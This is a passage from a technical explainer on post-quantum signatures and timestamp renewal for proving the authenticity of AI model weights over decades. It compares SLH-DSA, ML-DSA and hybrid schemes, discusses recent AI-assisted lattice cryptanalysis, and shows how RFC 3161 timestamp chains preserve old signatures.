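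Random choices sometimes coincide, and a Winternitz key can't survive a second use. The keys at the very bottom, which sign the actual messages, are therefore of another type, called FORS (forest of random subsets). Each FORS key consists of 22 hash trees with 2¹⁴ = 16,384 secret values apiece. To sign the example's manifest, the signer would:

1. hash the manifest together with a fresh random value;
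2. use 64 bits of the result to choose one of the 2⁶⁴ FORS keys;
3. split another 308 bits into 22 numbers of 14 bits, and publish the secret value that each number selects from its tree, with its path to the root;
4. sign the FORS key with a Winternitz key in the lowest layer, and add the signatures that connect this tree to the top.

A forger needs a manifest that leads to a FORS key already in use and selects only values that the signer has published. If a manifest leads to such a key, the chance that it selects only published values is 2⁻³⁰⁸ after one signature with that key and about 2⁻²⁸⁶ after two, so using a key twice does almost no harm.

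The 22 values with their paths take 22 × 15 × 32 = 10,560 bytes. Each of the eight layers adds a Winternitz signature of 2,144 bytes and a path of 256 bytes. With the 32-byte random value, the whole signature is 29,792 bytes. The smallest standard version uses 16-byte values, and its signatures are 7,856 bytes.

The private key is 128 bytes long, and the developer can restore it from a backup or hand it to a successor without needing a record of past signatures, but a thief could steal any copy.

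### Why these schemes suit a model publisher

Large signatures are a nuisance for websites, which send several with each new connection, but they add almost nothing to the size of a model. The 2 TB example model is about 67 million times the size of its SLH-DSA signature. According to NIST slides from 2025, signing with the smallest version of SLH-DSA takes 2.2 million hash calls, about 0.2 seconds on an older server processor. Hashing the weights takes 17 minutes whichever scheme the developer uses.

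A publisher also signs rarely, but SLH-DSA had to stay at full strength for 2⁶⁴ signatures per key. *Smaller Sphincs+* (Fluhrer and Dang, 2024) explains that NIST set this limit in its original call for proposals. A signer making 10 billion signatures a second would take over 58 years to reach it. With a lower limit, the scheme needs fewer keys, so designers can remove layers or make the FORS part smaller.

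*Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026), a NIST draft published in April 2026, defines six smaller versions meant for signing software, firmware and certificates. They allow 2²⁴ signatures per key, or about 16.8 million. A developer who signed something every minute would take almost 32 years to reach that limit. The signer has to keep count again, but a rough count is enough, so a backup a few hundred signatures out of date would cause no trouble.

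NIST accepted comments until June 12. On June 2, it told a pseudonymous developer that the new versions were still a draft and that it had no plan to revise FIPS 205 itself (conduition (2026), in *SLH-DSA non-standard chain lengths*). For a signature made in December 2026, the twelve versions in FIPS 205 are the better choice. A smaller signature would save only some kilobytes, and a verifier in 2076 might struggle to find software for draft settings that NIST later changed.

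### What the security rests on

A hash function can lose one of its security properties and keep the others, so it matters which part of the signature needs which.

| Part | What a forger would have to do | Property that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Winternitz chains and FORS values | Find a value that hashes to a known one | Preimage resistance |
| Hash trees | Find other inputs that give the same digest | Second-preimage resistance |
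| Secret values derived from the seed | Predict unpublished values from published ones | Output that looks random |
| Hash of the manifest inside the scheme | Find another manifest that fits an existing signature | A form of second-preimage resistance |
| File digests in the manifest | Replace a file after signing | Second-preimage resistance |
| File digests in the manifest | Prepare two files with one digest before signing | Collision resistance |

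Only the last row needs collision resistance, the property that usually fails first. Inside the scheme, the signer hashes the manifest together with a random value, so an outsider cannot prepare two colliding manifests in advance. NIST believes SLH-DSA would stay secure against forgers even if someone could find collisions in its hash functions.

The signer can choose the random value, so a dishonest developer might look for two manifests that share a signature, to show one to customers and the other to a court. For SLH-DSA-SHA2-256s, this would take about 2¹⁸⁶ attempts. Finding two weight files with the same SHA-256 digest would be easier, taking about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

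NIST warns that when a signer signs digests instead of the content itself, collisions in the function that made the digests can lead to forgeries. Those digests should be at least 64 bytes long to match the strength of the 32-byte versions. Otherwise, the manifest will be much weaker than the signature that protects it. The developer could list a SHA-512 digest next to each SHA-256 digest, which would add 6,400 bytes for the model's 100 weight files.

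### What a quantum computer could do to a hash function

In 1996, Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm that searches N possibilities in about √N steps. It starts with a superposition in which every possibility has the same small amplitude. The square of a possibility's amplitude is the probability of measuring it. Each step flips the sign of the right answer's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which makes the right answer slightly more likely. After about (π/4)√N steps, a measurement almost certainly gives the right answer.

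Finding a preimage of a 256-bit digest would therefore take about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. The steps have to run one after another, which would take nearly 10²² years at a billion hashes a second. Extra machines help less than in an ordinary search, because a million of them, each searching a millionth of the possibilities, would finish only a thousand times sooner.

The SLH-DSA versions with 16-byte values have a smaller margin. Grover's algorithm needs about 2⁶⁴ steps against them, which would take a single machine about 460 years at the same speed. That speed is extremely generous to the attacker, since one hash takes a quantum computer many thousands of error-corrected operations. A publisher who wants signatures to hold until 2526 can still avoid relying on this smaller margin by using the 32-byte version, which makes each signature 22 kilobytes larger.

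Researchers disagree more about collisions. Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp showed in 1997 that a quantum computer could find a collision in about 2^(n/3) steps for an n-bit digest, which is 2⁸⁵ for SHA-256. The attacker stores the digests of 2⁸⁵ random inputs, then uses Grover's algorithm to find another input whose digest matches any of them.

Daniel Bernstein objected in 2009 that this count ignores the cost of the memory, which the quantum computer must be able to read in superposition. An attacker who could afford that much hardware could build 2⁸⁵ ordinary processors instead. Those processors could split the usual 2¹²⁸ attempts among themselves and find a collision after only 2⁴³ steps each.

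In 2017, André Chailloux, María Naya-Plasencia and André Schrottenloher found a way to search for collisions with a small quantum computer and ordinary memory. For SHA-256, it takes about 2¹⁰² steps and 2⁵¹ stored values. If quantum and ordinary steps took the same time, about 50 million ordinary processors could find a collision just as quickly, and quantum steps will probably be much slower. Bernstein's objection therefore still applies in practice. Quantum collision search is a minor worry for the manifest, and SLH-DSA itself does not depend on collision resistance.

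### How long the signature could last

A new mathematical attack on the hash function is the greater danger. The history of MD5, a hash function from 1992, is encouraging. Researchers found collisions in 2004, and a laptop can now produce them in seconds. But the preimage attack that Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki published in 2009 takes about 2¹²³ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trial and error. A hash-based signature from the 1990s that used MD5 for its chains and trees would have stayed hard to forge long after MD5 lost its collision resistance.

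But this record comes from human cryptanalysts, and AI models found the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, so decades of failed human attempts are now weaker evidence of security. The companies' assurance about NIST's post-quantum standards covers SLH-DSA. That gives some reason to think preimages are still hard to find in the hash functions SLH-DSA uses, but no reason to think the same of collisions in SHA-256.

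An SLH-DSA signature made in 2026 with 32-byte hash values will probably still be hard to forge in 2076. Like XMSS and LMS, it depends only on the security of hash functions, whereas a lattice-based signature also needs certain lattice problems to stay hard. Nobody can give a meaningful probability that the signature will still be hard to forge in 2526, 500 years after it was made, because SHA-256 dates from 2001 and people have had only about 25 years to try to break it.

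### Problems that remain with a sound signature

An SLH-DSA key's certificate still expires, and a forger who breaks the certificate authority's P-256 key can still issue a false one. A verifier can avoid the certificate by accepting the developer's key directly as a trust anchor. The key is 64 bytes, short enough to print in a book, but the verifier then needs a reason to believe that the printed key is the developer's.

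A thief who has the private key can still backdate signatures, because an SLH-DSA signature contains no evidence of when it was made. A publisher who signs rarely can reduce this risk by making a separate key pair for each release and destroying the private key right after signing.

If someone learns to compute second preimages for SHA-256, the hash function used in the manifest, an attacker can replace the weights and the genuine signature will still verify. FIPS 205 includes versions of SLH-DSA that use SHAKE, a hash function of a different design, but choosing one of them would protect only the signature. To protect the weights, someone has to hash all 2 TB again with a stronger function before SHA-256 is broken.

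## How far can other post-quantum signatures be trusted, and does signing with several help?

Most organisations that adopt post-quantum signatures will probably choose ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in August 2024 together with SLH-DSA. ML-DSA signatures are much smaller than SLH-DSA's, but their security depends on lattices as well as on hash functions. A lattice is the regular grid of points made by adding whole-number multiples of fixed vectors. Anyone can find the grid point nearest to a given spot by eye in two dimensions, but nobody knows a feasible way to do it in a thousand, even with a quantum computer.

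### How ML-DSA signs

ML-DSA works with whole numbers modulo q = 8,380,417. The developer takes a public table of random numbers A and picks two secret lists of small numbers, s₁ and s₂. The public key consists of A and

t = As₁ + s₂ (mod q)

Without s₂, anyone could find s₁ by solving linear equations. The small errors in s₂ make that method fail, and recovering s₁ then amounts to finding a lattice point close to t. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors (LWE).

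In ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, s₁ has 1,792 numbers and s₂ has 2,048, all between −2 and 2. To save space and time, ML-DSA treats each group of 256 numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial, so A becomes an 8-by-7 table of polynomials. A lattice with this structure is called a module lattice, and the problem is then called Module-LWE. An attacker may be able to exploit the structure.

In outline, the developer signs the example model's manifest as follows:

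1. Pick a list y of random numbers, much larger than those in s₁, and compute the commitment w = Ay.
2. Hash the manifest with the leading digits of w to get the challenge c, a polynomial with 60 coefficients of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere.
3. Compute the response z = y + cs₁.
4. Publish c and z if they pass a size test. Otherwise, start again with a new y.

The verifier computes Az − ct, which equals w − cs₂. Because cs₂ is small, the result has the same leading digits as w, and hashing those digits with the manifest gives c again.

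The size test stops z from leaking the secret. Suppose y were a single number between −10 and 10, and cs₁ were 2. Then z could be as high as 12, and anyone who saw a 12 would know cs₁ was at least 2. If the developer publishes only values from −8 to 8, each comes from exactly one y for any cs₁ between −2 and 2. All the published values are equally likely, so they reveal nothing about cs₁. ML-DSA-87 tests thousands of numbers at once, and a signer needs about four attempts on average.

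Using the same y for two manifests would reveal s₁. ML-DSA derives y from the secret key, the manifest and fresh randomness, so restoring a backup does no harm.

### FN-DSA and the rest of NIST's contest

NIST is also standardising FN-DSA, formerly Falcon. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that it rests on a different lattice problem, called NTRU. The public key is the ratio g/f of two polynomials with small coefficients, and an attacker has to recover f and g. The signer hashes the message to a point in space and uses f and g to find a lattice point nearby. FN-DSA signatures are short, but signing normally uses floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to implement without leaking the key. FN-DSA was still a draft in August 2026, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting.

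NIST opened a separate contest for additional signature schemes in 2022, partly to avoid depending on lattices. In May 2026, Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) announced nine candidates for the third round. One has since dropped out, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*.

| Candidates | What a forger would have to do |
|---|---|
| UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA | Solve quadratic equations in many unknowns that have a hidden structure known to the signer |
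| MQOM | Solve random quadratic equations in many unknowns |
| SDitH | Correct the errors in a message under a random error-correcting code |
| FAEST | Find a key of the AES cipher from a sample of its output |
| SQIsign | Find a certain kind of map, called an isogeny, between two elliptic curves |
| HAWK (withdrawn) | Recognise a simple lattice after a secret change of coordinates |

FAEST is probably the most conservative of these, because it relies on AES, which has been studied for over 25 years. In February, Furue (2026) reported an attack in *Cryptanalysis on UOV and its Variants* that improves on earlier attacks against several proposed versions of UOV and SNOVA. SIKE, an isogeny-based encryption scheme in NIST's original contest, was broken by an attack that took about an hour on a laptop. SQIsign also uses isogenies, but it does not publish the extra information that this attack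 needed. NIST's next conference on the subject is due in the first half of 2027, according to Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026), so a developer signing in December 2026 has no finished standard from this list to use.

### Size hardly matters for a model

The table gives the smallest and largest versions of each scheme, with SLH-DSA in its slower, more compact form. Ed25519 is a widely used elliptic-curve scheme that a quantum computer could break.

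| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 3,732 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 7,219 |
| FN-DSA-512 (draft) | 897 | 666 | 1,563 |
| FN-DSA-1024 (draft) | 1,793 | 1,280 | 3,073 |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 7,888 |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-256s | 64 | 29,792 | 29,856 |

These differences matter to a website, but a model publisher can ignore them and choose on security alone. If a developer signed the example model with Ed25519 and the largest version of each of the three post-quantum schemes, the keys and signatures would total 40,244 bytes, about one 50-millionth of the model's 2 TB. Over a gigabit connection, the weights take about four and a half hours to download, and the keys and signatures would take about a third of a millisecond.

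### The attack on HAWK

HAWK's designers made the opposite choice and accepted extra risk for efficiency. The scheme starts with the grid of all whole-number points and hides it with a secret change of coordinates B. The public key, Q = B*B, where B* is the conjugate transpose of B, records the lengths of the new coordinate vectors and the angles between them, but not their directions.

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, describes how it works. The entries of B are polynomials with n coefficients, and changing the sign of every odd-power term gives another polynomial of the same kind. If τ is this sign change, the matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B) relates the secret coordinates to their altered version. An attacker cannot compute V directly without B, but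 can use Q to build a lattice in which V is one of the shortest vectors. Once the attacker finds V, a method that Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles published in 2025 turns it into a working key.

Most of the computation goes into searching for short vectors, and it grows exponentially with the dimension of the search. For HAWK-512, the attack reduces that dimension from 452 to 257, which lowers the estimated number of logic operations needed to recover a key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. For HAWK-1024, the estimate falls from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Straznickas and Weis ran the attack only on HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version that the designers offered as a challenge. They recovered two secret keys, each in a few hours on a single 96-core server. The attack does not apply to FN-DSA.

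According to Anthropic, finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the person directing the model was not an expert on lattices. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it on July 29, a day after the announcement.

This could be seen as just the failure of an experimental scheme. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that the underlying mathematics has not failed. A larger HAWK would still be secure, but too inefficient to compete. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a human researcher reached similar results later the same week, and that another team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK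 by a different mathematical route. So researchers could probably have found the attack anyway.

For an archive, though, the size of the loss matters more than who found the attack. HAWK-512 became about four trillion times easier to break. Breaking it still takes 2¹⁰⁸ operations, which is far too many for anyone today, but if the cost of computation halves every two years, they will cost as much in 2076 as 2⁸³ operations do now. A rich forger might be able to afford that, although the estimates leave out the cost of memory. Such an attack could therefore make a signature that has to last fifty years unsafe, even if it is harmless to a website, which can replace its keys.

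### The quantum algorithm of November 30

Anthropic's next result concerned the kind of lattice that ML-DSA uses. On November 30, the company published four papers with computer-checked proofs of their 132 main statements, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026). One paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Module-LWE. (ML-KEM is NIST's lattice standard for setting up encryption keys.)

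The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. If n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial and k, the rank, is the number of polynomials that the problem combines, then for a fixed k the number of steps grows roughly as

n^(C log n)

for some constant C that depends on k. Earlier attacks take a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. With C = 1 and logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the cost from 2¹⁰⁰ to only 2¹²¹ steps. An attack that took 2ⁿ steps would go from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸.

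The algorithm's constants are too large for it to be useful against current standards. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and companies, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which describes the computation required as "galactic". Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking ML-DSA-44, the smallest version. The best older attacks need vastly less computation and are already infeasible.

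ML-DSA's stronger versions also increase k while keeping n at 256, which gives the algorithm little advantage. FN-DSA instead keeps k at 2 and increases n from 512 to 1,024. Ryan considers all of these values of n much too small for the attack to matter, but the review group estimated the resources it would need only for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If someone improves the algorithm, FN-DSA may be the first to weaken.

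Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice scheme, but it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. The review group expects improvements to the quantum attack soon but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real systems.

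In a footnote, the group distinguishes this result from recent attacks on structured lattices, which it calls slightly subexponential and which need no quantum computer. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly the work of solving certain logic puzzles must grow as they get larger. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) dates OpenAI's announcement to October 26. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which names ChatGPT as its author, derives one such attack. It rewrites a form of LWE as a logic puzzle of size N, which takes about 2^(N/√log N) steps to solve, up to a constant in the exponent. Because √log N grows so slowly and the solver has so much fixed overhead, the attack would overtake existing ones only at astronomical sizes.

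At least one alarm about lattices was false. In August 2026, Daniel Simon claimed to have a quantum algorithm that would solve lattice problems in polynomial time, which would have been a much more serious threat. By August 15, three other researchers had proved that it could not work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

On December 3, NIST said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. That confidence seems reasonable for anyone choosing a scheme for the next few years, but it is weaker support for a signature that someone will check in 2076, because NIST and the review group can't assess attacks that nobody has found yet. The new algorithm gets its speed from the same structure that makes ML-DSA compact, and a model publisher doesn't need a compact signature.

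### Requiring two signatures to verify

The review group encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. For example, the developer could sign the manifest with both ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-SHA2-256s, under separate keys, and the verifier would accept the model only if both signatures verify. Together, the public keys would take 2,656 bytes and the signatures 34,419 bytes.

A forger then has to break both schemes. If a method could forge the pair, someone who wanted to break ML-DSA alone could generate an SLH-DSA key pair, combine it with the victim's ML-DSA key and run the method. The output would include a valid ML-DSA signature on a new manifest. The same approach works against SLH-DSA, so the pair is at least as hard to forge as the stronger scheme.

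All of this depends on the verifier requiring both signatures. If the verifier's software accepts either one, the forger needs to break only the weaker scheme. The forger could also leave out the SLH-DSA signature and claim that the developer never made one. The developer can prevent this by publishing the two keys as a single trust anchor, for example as one digest of both, with the rule that both signatures must be valid.

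### Would both schemes fail together?

The benefit of signing with two schemes depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. As an illustration, if each scheme had a 10% chance of failing by 2076 and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. If 4 of those 10 percentage points came from a cause that would break both schemes, the chance would be about 4.4%.

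Hashing is a possible shared cause of failure, since both schemes start by hashing the manifest, but they can use different hash functions. ML-DSA always uses SHAKE, while SLH-DSA-SHA2-256s uses SHA-256 and SHA-512, which belong to the SHA-2 family and have a different design. If a developer picked a SHAKE version of SLH-DSA instead, a severe break of SHAKE could defeat both signatures.

The bigger problem is that both signatures cover the same manifest, which identifies the weight files by their SHA-256 digests. A second-preimage attack on SHA-256 would defeat both signatures, and adding more signatures over the same digests wouldn't help.

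This also undermines the usual reason for adding ML-DSA to SLH-DSA. Unless SLH-DSA's own design or software is flawed, a forger can break this version only if SHA-2 fails severely. A failure that bad would probably also let the forger replace the weights without invalidating the ML-DSA signature.

The developer can fix this by listing a second digest of each file, computed with SHA3-512, which shares its internal design with SHAKE. The combination then survives any one of three failures:

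| What fails | What still protects the weights |
|---|---|
| Module lattices | SLH-DSA, with both sets of digests |
| SHA-2 | ML-DSA, with the SHA3-512 digests |
| SHA-3 and SHAKE | SLH-DSA, with the SHA-256 digests |

A substitute file would have to match both of the original file's digests, which is at least as hard as matching the stronger one but may not be much harder. Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that when hash functions process a file block by block, as SHA-256 does, finding a collision in two of them together takes little more work than finding one in the stronger function alone.

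Some failures would still break all the signatures at once. A thief who breaks into the signing server may find both private keys, so the developer should keep them on separate machines. A fast general method for solving puzzles whose answers are easy to check would defeat every signature scheme, because forging a signature is such a puzzle. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a step in that direction, but far too small to threaten SLH-DSA.

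### One conservative scheme or several?

The main argument for using SLH-DSA alone is simplicity. It relies on a secure hash function, which the manifest needs anyway. ML-DSA adds an assumption about lattices that may turn out to be false, as well as a key, a specification and a software library that someone has to preserve until 2076. If both signatures must verify, losing any of these makes the check fail even when the weights are genuine. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also accepts hash-based signatures on their own, although it has advised combining other post-quantum schemes with older ones during the transition.

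People who prefer signing with several schemes can cite HAWK, which lost 42 bits of security in a week in 2026, to its reviewers' surprise. AI models may find an equally unexpected weakness in a hash function. Software mistakes are probably a more likely cause of failure than new mathematics. For instance, a faulty random number generator could make an SLH-DSA key guessable, but a separately written ML-DSA program on another machine would be unlikely to have the same fault. Adding ML-DSA-87 for this extra protection takes only about 7 kilobytes.

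For the example model, SLH-DSA alone is a sound choice and ML-DSA alone is hard to justify. Using both is somewhat better, provided that the manifest has two kinds of digest and the developer publishes the rule that both signatures must verify. Lost software is a weaker objection to using both than it looks, because if nobody can run ML-DSA in 2076, a verifier can still choose to rely on SLH-DSA and accept weaker protection. Adding FN-DSA as a third scheme would help less because, like ML-DSA, it is based on structured lattices. FAEST would be a better third scheme if NIST standardises it.

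### What model-signing tools support

Developers cannot yet do this with the usual tools. The instructions for the OpenSSF model-signing software describe elliptic-curve keys, and the post-quantum schemes Trail of Bits has written for Sigstore are trial versions. Ryan notes that some systems have begun to use ML-DSA to sign software and certificates. For AI models, *QCIVET* (Yeniaras and Karimov, 2026) mentions a proposal called MBOM-PQC, which would use post-quantum signatures to record how one model derives from another.

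In the meantime, the developer can sign the manifest separately with a general-purpose tool such as OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library that has supported both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA since version 3.5, released in April 2025. The developer would create the normal OpenSSF bundle, sign a copy of its manifest under both schemes, and publish the results next to the bundle. The extra signatures should stay outside the model's directory, because the standard check covers nearly every file there and may fail if new ones appear. That check also ignores the extra signatures and relies only on the elliptic-curve one, so until the tools change, anyone who wants the stronger protection has to verify the post-quantum signatures separately.

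## How can an old signature stay valid after its algorithm is broken?

A signature can stay valid after its algorithm is broken if a verifier has proof that it existed before anyone could forge it. Someone who learns to forge ECDSA signatures in 2040 can backdate a forgery, but a witness could not have seen it in 2026. The developer of the example model therefore needs a witness to the signature in December 2026, and the witness's statement must also remain verifiable after its own cryptography is broken.

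### Timestamping the data instead of the paper

Inventors used to prove priority with laboratory notebooks, whose numbered, sewn-in pages are hard to alter without leaving traces. A digital file can be altered without leaving such traces. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for a way to date the data itself, whatever medium it is stored on.

"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" begins with a "digital safety-deposit box", a service that keeps a dated copy of every file. For the example model, the developer would have to upload 2 TB to a company that could read the weights, lose them or agree to falsify the date. Sending only a digest removes most of these problems. The service adds the date and time to the digest, signs the result and sends it back, so it doesn't have to keep anything.

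The service could still lie about the date, and Haber and Stornetta proposed two remedies. In one, each timestamp includes data from the one before, so to backdate a file, the service would have to fit it into a sequence that its customers already hold. In the other, the file's digest determines a random selection of customers, who each sign the date. If half of all customers were corrupt and 100 had to sign, a cheat would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ digests to get a selection made up only of accomplices.

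### What a timestamping authority signs

Commercial timestamping services mostly rely on their customers' trust instead. They use the RFC 3161 protocol, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) specified in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The developer hashes the bundle containing the manifest, signature and certificate, then sends the digest to the timestamping authority. The authority replies with a status code and, if it accepts the request, a signed token.

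| Field | In the request | In the token |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | The bundle's SHA-256 digest and the name of the hash function | The same |
| Nonce | A large random number (optional) | The same |
| Policy | The rules the developer wants the authority to follow (optional) | The rules it followed |
| Serial number | – | A number the authority never reuses |
| Time | – | For example, 20261205143000Z, or 14:30:00 UTC on December 5, 2026, with an optional margin of error |
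| Signature | – | The authority's signature over the fields above |

The developer checks the signature and compares the digest and nonce with those in the request. The nonce prevents an attacker from passing off an old reply as a new one. The developer can also ask for the authority's certificate, which an archive will need later.

The authority never sees the weights. Adams and colleagues forbid it to examine anything about the digest except its length, or to name the customer in the token. The token therefore shows only that the digest existed at 14:30 on that day. The weights could be older, and an honest authority will issue a token for a forged bundle because it cannot recognise one.

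With the token, a verifier in 2076 can check the developer's signature as of December 2026. The certificate must have been valid on the token's date, and any revocation must have come later. The certificate's expiry in 2028 and the key's leak in 2029 then don't matter, provided that someone kept the revocation records.

If a thief copies a timestamp authority's private key, verifiers can't trust any token signed with it unless the authority has an audit trail that separates genuine tokens from backdated ones. When an authority retires a key, it revokes the key's certificate. If it forgets to record a reason, the standard requires verifiers to reject every token the key ever signed. Getting tokens from two authorities protects against both problems and adds only a few kilobytes.

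### Renewing a timestamp

Haber and Stornetta noticed that timestamps depend more on a hash function staying secure than some other uses do. If a bank authenticates transfers with a function that someone later breaks, the old transfers remain valid, but every timestamp made with that function would be in doubt. They suggested timestamping the old timestamp with a stronger method before the old method fails.

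Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) admitted in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that the 1991 method had one detail wrong. It renewed only the timestamp, which identifies the file by its old digest. If that digest uses SHA-256 and someone learns to compute second preimages for it, they can produce different weights that match the old timestamp, however strong the newer one is. The new timestamp must therefore cover both the old timestamp and a hash of the file made with a new function. In 2021, Long Meng and Liqun Chen found that timestamping standards were still ambiguous about how customers should renew the hash functions they apply to their own data.

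Bayer and colleagues gave the argument for a single renewal, and it extends to any number by induction. Let D be the weights and the manifest, and σ the developer's signature with its certificate. The tokens T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ date from times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. T₁ covers D and σ, and each later token covers D, σ and all the tokens before it. Let b₀ be the moment when someone can first forge σ, and bᵢ the moment when someone can first forge Tᵢ or defeat its hash function. The chain is sound if

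t₁ < b₀, t₂ < b₁, …, tₙ < bₙ₋₁, and today < bₙ

The verifier starts with the latest token, Tₙ. It is still secure today, so D, σ and all the earlier tokens existed at tₙ. Nobody could forge Tₙ₋₁ at that time, so Tₙ₋₁ is genuine and its date is correct. By the same reasoning, Tₙ₋₂ is genuine, and so on down to T₁. D and σ therefore existed at t₁, before anyone could forge σ.

Only the latest timestamp in the chain has to be secure today. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), which defines the standard format for storing such chains, requires each earlier timestamp to be valid as of the date of the next one, and the last to be valid when the verifier checks it.

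### Three timestamps for the example model

Suppose the next fifty years go like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The developer signs with ECDSA P-256 and gets T₁ from an authority that uses 3,072-bit RSA and SHA-256 |
| 2036 | An archive hashes everything again with SHA3-512 and gets T₂ from an authority that uses ML-DSA-87 |
| 2040 | Quantum computers can forge ECDSA and RSA signatures |
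| 2050 | Someone finds a practical collision attack on SHA-256 |
| 2055 | The archive gets T₃ from an authority that uses SLH-DSA, again with SHA3-512 |
| 2060 | Someone breaks ML-DSA |
| 2076 | A verifier checks the model |

In 2076, SLH-DSA and SHA3-512 are still secure, so T₃ proves that the weights, the signature and both earlier tokens existed in 2055. ML-DSA was secure in 2055, so T₂ is genuine and the rest existed in 2036. RSA and SHA-256 were secure in 2036, so T₁ is genuine and the developer's signature existed in December 2026. By 2076 attackers can forge signatures in three of the four schemes in the chain, but the conclusion still holds. The authorities' three signatures take up about 35 kilobytes, and each renewal requires hashing all 2 TB again.

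The last step also assumes that nobody could forge P-256 signatures in December 2026. If the rumoured attack is real, someone might already be able to forge them, and later timestamps can't repair that. A developer who signs this month should add an SLH-DSA signature and have T₁ cover both signatures.

Suppose the archive never got T₂. In 2045, a forger computes the developer's ECDSA key and the first authority's RSA key. The forger alters a weight file, signs the new manifest and makes a false T₁ dated December 2026. In 2055, the forger sends a digest of the whole collection to an honest authority, which issues a genuine T₃. The verifier in 2076 may then find two models, each with a valid T₃ and an apparently valid T₁, and can't tell from the cryptography which is real.

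T₂ prevents this because the forger would also need an ML-DSA token dated 2036. Nobody can forge one until 2060, which is too late to get a genuine token from 2055. A verifier who knows that RSA was broken in 2040 should therefore reject any chain that was not renewed between 2026 and 2040.

How much a missing token costs depends on which one it is:

| Missing token | What the verifier can conclude in 2076 | Who could have made a forgery |
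|---|---|---|
| T₁ | The signature existed by 2036 | Anyone who stole the developer's key by 2036 |
| T₂ | The signature existed by 2055 | Anyone who could break ECDSA and RSA by 2055 |
| T₃ | Nothing about the date | Anyone who could break ECDSA, RSA and ML-DSA by 2076 |

### A trainer who prepares two models

The collision attack of 2050 does no harm to this chain, because the developer fixed the weights long before it.

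But suppose a dishonest trainer already had a secret collision attack on SHA-256 in 2026. The trainer could prepare harmless and harmful versions of a weight file with the same digest. The manifest, the signature and T₁ would be valid for both. The trainer could release the harmless model, then years later present the harmful one and use these records as false proof that it was the original.

Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger demonstrated this trick with MD5 in 2007. They prepared 12 PDF files with the same digest, each naming a different winner of the 2008 US presidential election, then published the digest and announced that they had predicted the winner.

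Renewal doesn't solve the problem, because in 2036 the trainer can have both versions hashed with SHA3-512 and get a separate T₂ for each. Haber and Stornetta saw that a signer has good reason to follow the rules, since a weak signature hurts the signer, but that a dishonest customer of a timestamping service may benefit from a hash function with easy collisions.

Useful collisions are somewhat harder to find when both files have to make sense. English text carries about one bit of information per 8-bit character, so only about one in 128ᴺ strings of N bytes is acceptable English. This requirement protects model weights much less, because the trainer can vary the last bits of many parameters and still have a working model.

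The best defence is again a manifest with both SHA-256 and SHA3-512 digests, since the two files would have to collide under both functions. The site that hosts the model can also timestamp its own SHA3-512 digest of the files it serves, so that the trainer could no longer claim that the public had received the other version.

An attacker can also use collisions against the authority. The authority signs a digest of the token's contents, so an attacker could try to prepare two tokens with the same digest, one with today's date and one with an earlier date, and get the authority to sign the first. The signature would then be valid for the backdated token too. The attacker would have to predict the serial number and the exact time, but researchers managed this in 2008 against a certificate authority that used MD5. The nonce comes after the date in an RFC 3161 token, and the customer chooses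 it, so if the authority accepts very long nonces, the attacker can use the nonce to hold the data that makes the two tokens collide.

The demands on SHA-256 in the example therefore change over time:

| Period | What SHA-256 has to resist | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Until T₁ | Collisions | The trainer can prepare two models |
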